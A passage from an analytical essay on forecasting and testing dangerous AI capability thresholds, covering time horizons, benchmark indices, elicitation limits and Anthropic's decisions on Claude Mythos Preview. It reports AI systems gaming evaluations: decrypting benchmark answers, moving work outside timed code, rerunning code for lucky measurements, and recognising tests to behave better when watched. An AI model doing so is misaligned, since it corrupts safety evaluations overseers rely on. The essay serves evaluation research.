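Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would still apply to developers who use better algorithms to train a stronger model with the same compute, because those algorithms also lower the model's loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. In December, he published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but he objected to basing a limit on loss because it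 doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica picks out two further problems that Anthropic raised. A limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and in the meantime they could find better ways to train models.

OpenAI's record strongly supports the objection that training loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of that progress.

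Developers might also game a limit by making a model's perplexity artificially high. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* also proves that, for a class of language models, a model that predicts one sequence accurately and confidently must get some other sequence wrong while still having very low perplexity on it. The proof doesn't show that such sequences are common, so it is a weaker reason for doubt than OpenAI's own figures.

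Ivanov also estimated how much progress would continue despite a limit, using 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52 percent (plausible range 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens Ord's objection to using code.

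If the estimate holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half at most. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and compute to reinforcement learning. Like a fixed compute threshold, a fixed perplexity limit would also allow more capable models each year, so developers would have to keep tightening it to hold ability constant.

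## Predicting crossing dates from trends and expert judgement

Developers can also forecast a crossing date by measuring how capable each new finished model is, plotting the results by release date, and extending the line until it reaches the threshold. Unlike a forecast based on perplexity, this one includes the effect of post-training. But it works only while progress continues at roughly its recent pace, and that pace changed in 2024.

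### How METR computes a time horizon

A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR introduced this measure in 2025. The hours indicate how difficult the task is, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each model tried each task about eight times.

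For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. A larger β makes the chance of success fall more sharply as tasks get longer.

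Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. METR (2026) gives a formula for calculating horizons at other success rates from the same curve. At 80 percent, Claude's horizon was about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. On that curve, the model completes a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its 99 percent horizon would be about 36 seconds, though METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but a plan that must work the first time needs a much higher rate.

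A model's success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length, which the average doesn't show. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer therefore can't tell from the horizon alone whether a model can do a particular dangerous task.

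### How fast horizons have grown

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 30 minutes | 14–59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1–4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8–20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

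Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (212 days, with a plausible range of 171 to 249). The pace then seems to have picked up. In the table, the doubling time fell from almost eight months between GPT-4 and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to four months between that model and Claude Opus 4.5.

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but the estimate for recent years became much shorter. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer increase it so quickly.

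Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

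The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

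The same proportional increase in task length, measured in human time, is also harder for a model at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, and their horizons grew faster afterwards, which strengthens the case that the speed-up was real.

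### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining the results of many benchmarks. Averaging the scores wouldn't work, because models take different tests and the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI instead borrows a method from exam scoring called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. For a companion index in mathematics, it gives the formula as

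P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one. Their scores can't be compared directly, but if other models have taken both tests, their results show how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

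Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, though it could lie anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Scores grew by about 8 points a year before the bend and about 15 after, a speed-up of 1.85 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.1. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40 percent speed-up from October 2024.

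A bent line will nearly always fit past data better than a straight one, so Epoch AI later ran a harder test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, separate lines for reasoning models and older models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports the speed-up but not any exact growth rate. All three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in laboratory biology may not have sped up as much.

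A point on the index has no fixed practical meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A forecast of a model's score, like a forecast of its loss, therefore doesn't show which dangerous abilities the model will have. Time horizons are easier to connect to a threat, because someone can at least estimate how long the work involved would take a skilled person.

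### From a trend to a date

Imagine a developer whose best model has a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR could measure reliably in mid-2026. The developer believes that a model becomes dangerous at 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. The number of doublings between the two is

log₂(333 / 16) = 4.4

If the doubling time is four months, the model's successors reach the threshold in about 18 months, compared with 31 months if it is seven. But the threshold is a judgement about how much work a catastrophe would require, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

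| Where danger really begins | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 hours | 2.4 | 10 months | 17 months |
| 333 hours | 4.4 | 18 months | 31 months |
| 1,332 hours | 6.4 | 26 months | 45 months |

A fourfold error in the threshold shifts the crossing date by two doublings, which is 8 months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. That is about as much as the disagreement over the pace shifts it. Requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50 delays the date by a similar amount, because 80 percent horizons are four or five times shorter. Exponential growth keeps these errors fairly small, since even a large mistake about the difficulty of an attack shifts the date by only a few doublings. Faster growth makes the error in the date smaller, but it also gives the developer less time to recover from the mistake.

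A much larger correction may apply to ordinary work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80 percent success, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a crossing by 20 months at the faster pace and by almost three years at the slower one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

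These ratios compare company data with horizons inferred from the Epoch index, not with horizons METR measured, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Kwa and colleagues had looked for the same problem by scoring their own tasks for messy features, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the cleaner ones. But none of those tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper, so this finding doesn't rule out Naam's. The correction matters most for thresholds on automated AI research, which involves a lot of judgement, and probably matters less for hacking, where success is easy to check.

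### How past forecasts turned out

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have grown to about 8 hours by November 2026, but the best models had reached about 40 hours by then. Two more doublings would take them to about 167 hours by the middle of 2027 at the current pace. Even if growth slowed immediately to a doubling every seven months, they would reach 167 hours in early 2028, before the forecast range begins.

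The range was too narrow because it mainly reflected uncertainty about the past slope and left out the chance that the slope would change, although the paper did discuss that chance. Models from 2024 alone implied a doubling every 104 days, close to the pace that followed, but the researchers had too few of those models to rely on the figure.

Expert judgement can in principle correct a trend for news of this kind. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one attempt. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more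 than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The work-week figure from November is at the upper end of the January forecast and well below the March one. Cotra's first forecast was too low, and the correction may have been too high, although measurement at this length is so uncertain that a true horizon of 100 hours is still possible. Extrapolating the recent trend would have done better than either forecast. Horizons had doubled every four months between October 2024 and November 2025, and another year at that pace would have taken them from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to about 38. This suggests giving recent growth much more weight than the long-run average, though one success doesn't prove the rule.

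The virologists who forecast the results of the Active Site laboratory trial greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without an AI model. Because experts don't always underestimate AI, a developer can't correct their forecasts by always moving the dates earlier.

### Claude Mythos Preview against the trend

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. If trend lines can provide early warning, they should have shown roughly when such a model would arrive.

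Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal benchmarks, had risen by about 15.5 points a year before Mythos. The company estimated that growth had since been 1.86 times as fast if measured from Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if measured from Claude Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because a single new model accounts for most of the change. Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend. A forecaster who had adopted the steeper trend in April would have overestimated Opus 4.7. Dismissing Mythos as an exception would also have been a mistake, because it was the most dangerous model then in existence.

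The jump was clearer in hacking, which requires both finding a flaw in software and building an exploit that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend measured since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A company relying on the trend would have expected a model as good as Mythos in November 2026.

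Some people had disputed the jump because Mythos and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on several benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the scores were similar because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos and some of the benchmarks were too easy to distinguish the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

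It is harder to say whether Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for these searches, so the organisations may just have searched more. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos probably improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

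The date predicted from the trend in exploit building was wrong by about seven months. There was no trend to extend for finding flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for that skill on which the best models still had much room to improve.

### Whether a rough forecast is enough

A developer needs its safeguards ready by the time a threshold is crossed, which doesn't require knowing the exact date, and being a year early is far better than being a month late. On this view, an error of seven months is tolerable if the developer plans for it.

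In the earlier example, suppose the safeguards take six months to build. A developer that plans for the central estimate of 18 months starts work in month 12. If a jump like the one in exploit building brings the crossing forward by seven months, the dangerous model arrives in month 11, before the work has begun. A developer that plans for the earliest date in the table, month 10, starts in month 4 and finishes a month before the model arrives.

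This is a good reason to plan around the early end of a forecast, but the early end has to be realistic. For the one-month horizon, the earliest date in the 2025 range will probably turn out to be more than a year too late. Cotra's January forecast would have been more useful to a cautious planner, because the upper end of its range was close to what METR reported in November. Revising forecasts often also helps. Cotra recognised the error within two months, whereas a company that forecast only once a year would have had no reason to change its plans. How much extra time to allow depends on the safety margin a company wants.

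Even a cautious planner needs measurements of the dangerous skill itself, or of something that reliably rises with it. There is a long series of such measurements for software and a shorter one for exploit building, but there are still too few laboratory trials with novices to show a trend.

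## What tests of a trained model can rule out

Developers can use forecasts to estimate when a dangerous ability will appear, but only tests of the finished model can show whether it has. Success on these tests is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer system once, under fair conditions, has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack it or have been given poor tools or too few attempts.

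Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have seen the best the model can do. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs a rule-out, a finding that the model is below the threshold, which is a kind of upper bound.

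### How a failure can count as evidence

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, describes how to rule out a dangerous ability by showing that a model fails an easier task, one that any model with the ability could do. Before accepting the failure, the developer tries to get the model to succeed, working as hard as someone who had stolen its weights might. That can mean retraining the model to attempt harmful tasks, connecting it to the best available tools, or running several copies as a team.

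Google DeepMind researchers apply the same logic to scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives its developer in pursuit of a goal of its own. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out what situation it is in and reason about how to get around oversight, both of which are prerequisites for scheming. The researchers argue that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully, and that this was true of the Gemini models of the time.

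Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such failures are reassuring, because a model that narrowly fails every part of a task might learn the missing skills from material it encounters while working. They also point out that an easier ability and a dangerous one could appear together, perhaps because a single improvement in training produced both. This is a strong objection to using the easier ability as an early warning. It is a weaker objection to using the easier ability's absence to rule out the dangerous one, which only requires that a model without the first also lacks the second.

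Their claim about upper bounds is correct, but a developer doesn't always need an upper bound. To guard against misuse, as they concede, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers could. As long as nobody steals the weights, a company has advantages over attackers, because it can test a version that never refuses and can retrain it for the task. Those advantages are probably enough against amateurs, but may not be enough against a government with its own specialists. They don't help with a misaligned model, which might use abilities that no human tester has found.

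### Stand-in tasks and small samples

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one of these easier stand-in tasks. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a complete laboratory protocol for a known virus in up to 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 failures as notable. The 12 people who used Mythos averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6.

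This is a sensible stand-in, because someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work. But the groups were small, so a difference of one or two failures between them doesn't mean much. People using the older Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using its successor, though they also had four days rather than three to fit in their 16 hours.

Sampling error also affects tests that a computer can run many times. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still plausible (at 95 percent confidence) is

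1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

Twenty straight failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 14 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 straight failures. The same arithmetic applies when a developer wants to show that a model rarely fails. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. The tasks must also be nearly free of faults. If 2 percent of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and METR would have to report its 99 percent horizon as zero.

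Small success rates matter when an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has an 82 percent chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, but an attacker who runs it 200 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

### Where to put the cut-off

A developer also has to decide which score counts as a warning. A false negative places a model below the capability threshold when it has crossed it, and a false positive does the reverse. Lowering the cut-off score reduces false negatives but produces more false positives. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the cut-off was 0.80. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos scored 0.81, so almost identical results fell on opposite sides of the cut-off. Anthropic is right to weigh many tests together rather than rely on a gap that small.

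How much comfort a negative result should give depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Let c again be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold and m the chance that the tests miss a crossing, and let p be the chance of a false positive. After the tests place a model below the threshold, the chance that it has crossed anyway is

c × m / [c × m + (1 − c) × (1 − p)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 0.2 and p is 0.1. If the developer thought before testing that a crossing had a 5 percent chance, a negative result lowers that to about 1 percent, but if the developer started at 50 percent, it leaves about an 18 percent chance. The same tests can therefore be good enough for last year's model but too weak for this year's, if this year's was thought more likely to have crossed the threshold.

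### How much ability testers miss

The chance of a false negative depends heavily on how well testers elicit a model's capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe an example from hacking, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type in one set of tests. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work, and it exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

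Davidson and colleagues had described the general pattern in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated that such improvements raised performance as much as training with several times the original compute would. METR cites that work in its template and asks developers to repeat their tests at least every six months to catch such improvements, and to run new tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold.

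These examples are old, and newer models might need less help because companies now train them to use tools. But Anthropic's 2026 results still show a large gap on at least one task, making a piece of code for AI chips run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work, and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
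| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399× |

Opus 4.6 fell short of the eight-hour level with the standard scaffold, but with the experimental one it passed the 40-hour level and beat the score that Mythos, a much more capable model, got with the standard scaffold. A change of scaffold can therefore matter as much as a new generation of model. The more than twofold difference between scaffolds is not a general estimate of how much testers miss, because it comes from one task and the table gives only each model's best attempt.

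Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens of text in its tests, although they could handle a million. The company reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and its conclusions did not change.

Testers also have little time. METR typically spends one or two weeks measuring a new model's time horizon. It tries different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, runs the model six times on each task in the actual test, and checks whether the model ran out of computing budget. After release, users may have a year or more to find ways to make the model perform better.

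Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers. In the same suite as the speed-up task, Mythos moved work outside the part of a program that the testers were timing. Anthropic excluded attempts where it found such cheating. A success therefore proves an ability only if someone has checked how the model achieved it. When testers are trying to rule out an ability, overestimating the model is less dangerous than underestimating it, because it leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones.

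### When the tests run out

To rule out a dangerous capability, developers need a test that the model fails. By the spring of 2026, the best models were passing most of the tests they had relied on.

METR tested an early version of Mythos in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR then added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a time horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks shorter than that horizon and plenty that are longer. If a model succeeds at almost every task, the result depends on the few it still fails.

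*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would fix this, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour to establish how long each task takes. One person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks off to do it.

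A saturated test can still be useful if the threshold is far enough away. If a developer thinks danger begins at 333 hours, as in the earlier example, METR's range for Mythos is well below it. But METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, so the top of that range depends on the shape of the fitted curve rather than on failures METR observed.

Anthropic said that its tests for AI research ability no longer provided evidence that Mythos was below the threshold. The model had cleared the eight-hour level on every task that Anthropic reported, and the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that had one.

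### Staff judgement as a substitute

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed it, mainly because employees had used the model heavily and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model reran identical code about 160 times, trying to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best.

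Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffold. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. A follow-up meant only to lower people's estimates would have biased the result. Still, it is hard to use the survey to rule out this capability when five of the 18 people gave answers that the company doesn't believe.

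In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (geometric mean). Anthropic argued that this was consistent with progress less than doubling, because research also requires computing power for experiments, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the fourfold figure means. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as having its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could also mean that the staff's current tasks would take four times as long without AI. That is a much weaker claim, because people with AI take on work they otherwise wouldn't bother with. Redwood's low-confidence guess for the speedup in the first sense is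 1.55x.

The two organisations also disagree about how faster staff translate into faster progress. In Redwood's rough model, two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs. If staff work S times as fast while computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of

(2/3) × S^a + 1/3

The exponent a measures how heavily research depends on people rather than computing power. Redwood's best guess is 0.55, but it also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows what each value implies.

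| Exponent a | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

If the fourfold figure has the stronger meaning and the exponent is 0.7, Mythos had already crossed the threshold. None of the three values supports Anthropic's estimate that doubling would take about 40-fold uplift. But progress would be only about 18 percent faster with Redwood's guess of 1.55 and its preferred exponent.

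Anthropic was probably right that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, but the productivity survey is weak evidence for this. The company got better evidence by checking particular cases. When employees reported early on that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself, Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. Interviews with the researchers behind Mythos also indicated that people had made the main advances without much help from AI. Anthropic did not publish the details but gave some of them to outside reviewers.

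It also argued that any speed-up in building Mythos would have come from older models, and so would not count against Mythos. Redwood replies convincingly that if weaker models had produced a large speed-up, a stronger model should produce a larger one.

To improve these surveys, Redwood wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It would prefer that an outside group interview employees who understand the different meanings of uplift. These changes would make the answers comparable between companies, though employees would still be judging a product they have a stake in.

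### The decision of May 2025

When tests can't determine whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, a developer can apply the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3, the third of its safety levels.

A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this level not to need the safeguards, but had shown some improvement on the stand-in tasks. The company therefore began preparing the safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them.

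Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It added that determining whether a model has crossed it takes longer as models get closer. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

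Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger protections unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic noted in the announcement that it could remove the protections later if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

There is a good argument for this rule. Suppose that, if a model had crossed the threshold, the safeguards would prevent harm 100 times as great as the burden they impose. They are then worth using once the chance of a crossing passes 1 percent, and no test available in 2025 could have shown that the chance was lower than that. The burden was also modest. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that block dangerous exchanges about biological weapons. They required a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic also gained practice with the safeguards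 before it was sure it needed them.

The complaint against the rule is that safeguards start when the tests stop being informative, not when a model reaches the stated level of danger. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore have different duties because one wrote harder questions. The public also learns less, since "we could not rule it out" applies to anything from a nearly harmless model to one well past the threshold.

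In biology this drawback is worth accepting, because the line moves in the cautious direction. The complaint is stronger where the next safeguards are expensive or don't exist yet, because the developer then has a strong reason to find another way to rule the threshold out. Anthropic's decisions about Mythos a year later fit that worry. It said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with known biological weapons, and it applied the safeguards it already had. Its tests could no longer rule out the AI research threshold either, but there it relied on staff judgement and concluded that the model had not crossed it, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

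By then Anthropic had rewritten its policy. The new version still requires the company to say whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk, and the Mythos system card puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out. This approach reflects the evidence more accurately, but it also makes it easier to go ahead without showing that a model is below a threshold. Under METR's stricter template, a developer that can't produce reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability must either put the safeguards in place or stop developing and deploying until it can.

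### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Developers also test conduct, such as whether a model deceives people or takes dangerous shortcuts, and those results are harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to look for it in the model's written reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in Mythos with a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. In simulated conversations designed to test its conduct, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness, most of it unwritten, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. In real coding work inside the company, the tool found awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns. Anthropic acknowledges that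 real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false alarms than coding does, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the detections in the simulated conversations are not all false alarms.

Recognition of tests has become more common since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from a newer method in which an AI judge scores whole transcripts. A high score means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice.

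| Model | Transcripts with a high awareness score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages count whole transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6 percent of turns for Mythos Preview. The trend isn't confined to one company. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to a lab called Neo Research and says the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

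cheema's complaint is that Anthropic measures how often its models recognise a test but says little about how far this changes their behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers have tried to find out in several ways, and the answers differ.

In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, then repeated its conduct tests. The model misbehaved moderately more often, mostly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and efforts to gain power changed little, and the model still behaved better overall than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

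peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a much larger effect in a quick and tentative experiment. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. After peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

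*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the other direction. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

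This fits peralice's result better than it seems, because the sentence peralice added also revealed what the benchmark measured. If a model's guess about the test's purpose is what matters, a developer can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every result. The developer would have to compare each model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, which OpenAI says it has started to do.

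Conduct tests also face a severe form of the sampling problem. If a model takes no bad actions in a thousand tests, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 bad actions in a million uses. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low in a later system card, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in which its models behaved badly during cybersecurity evaluations.

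### Underperforming on purpose

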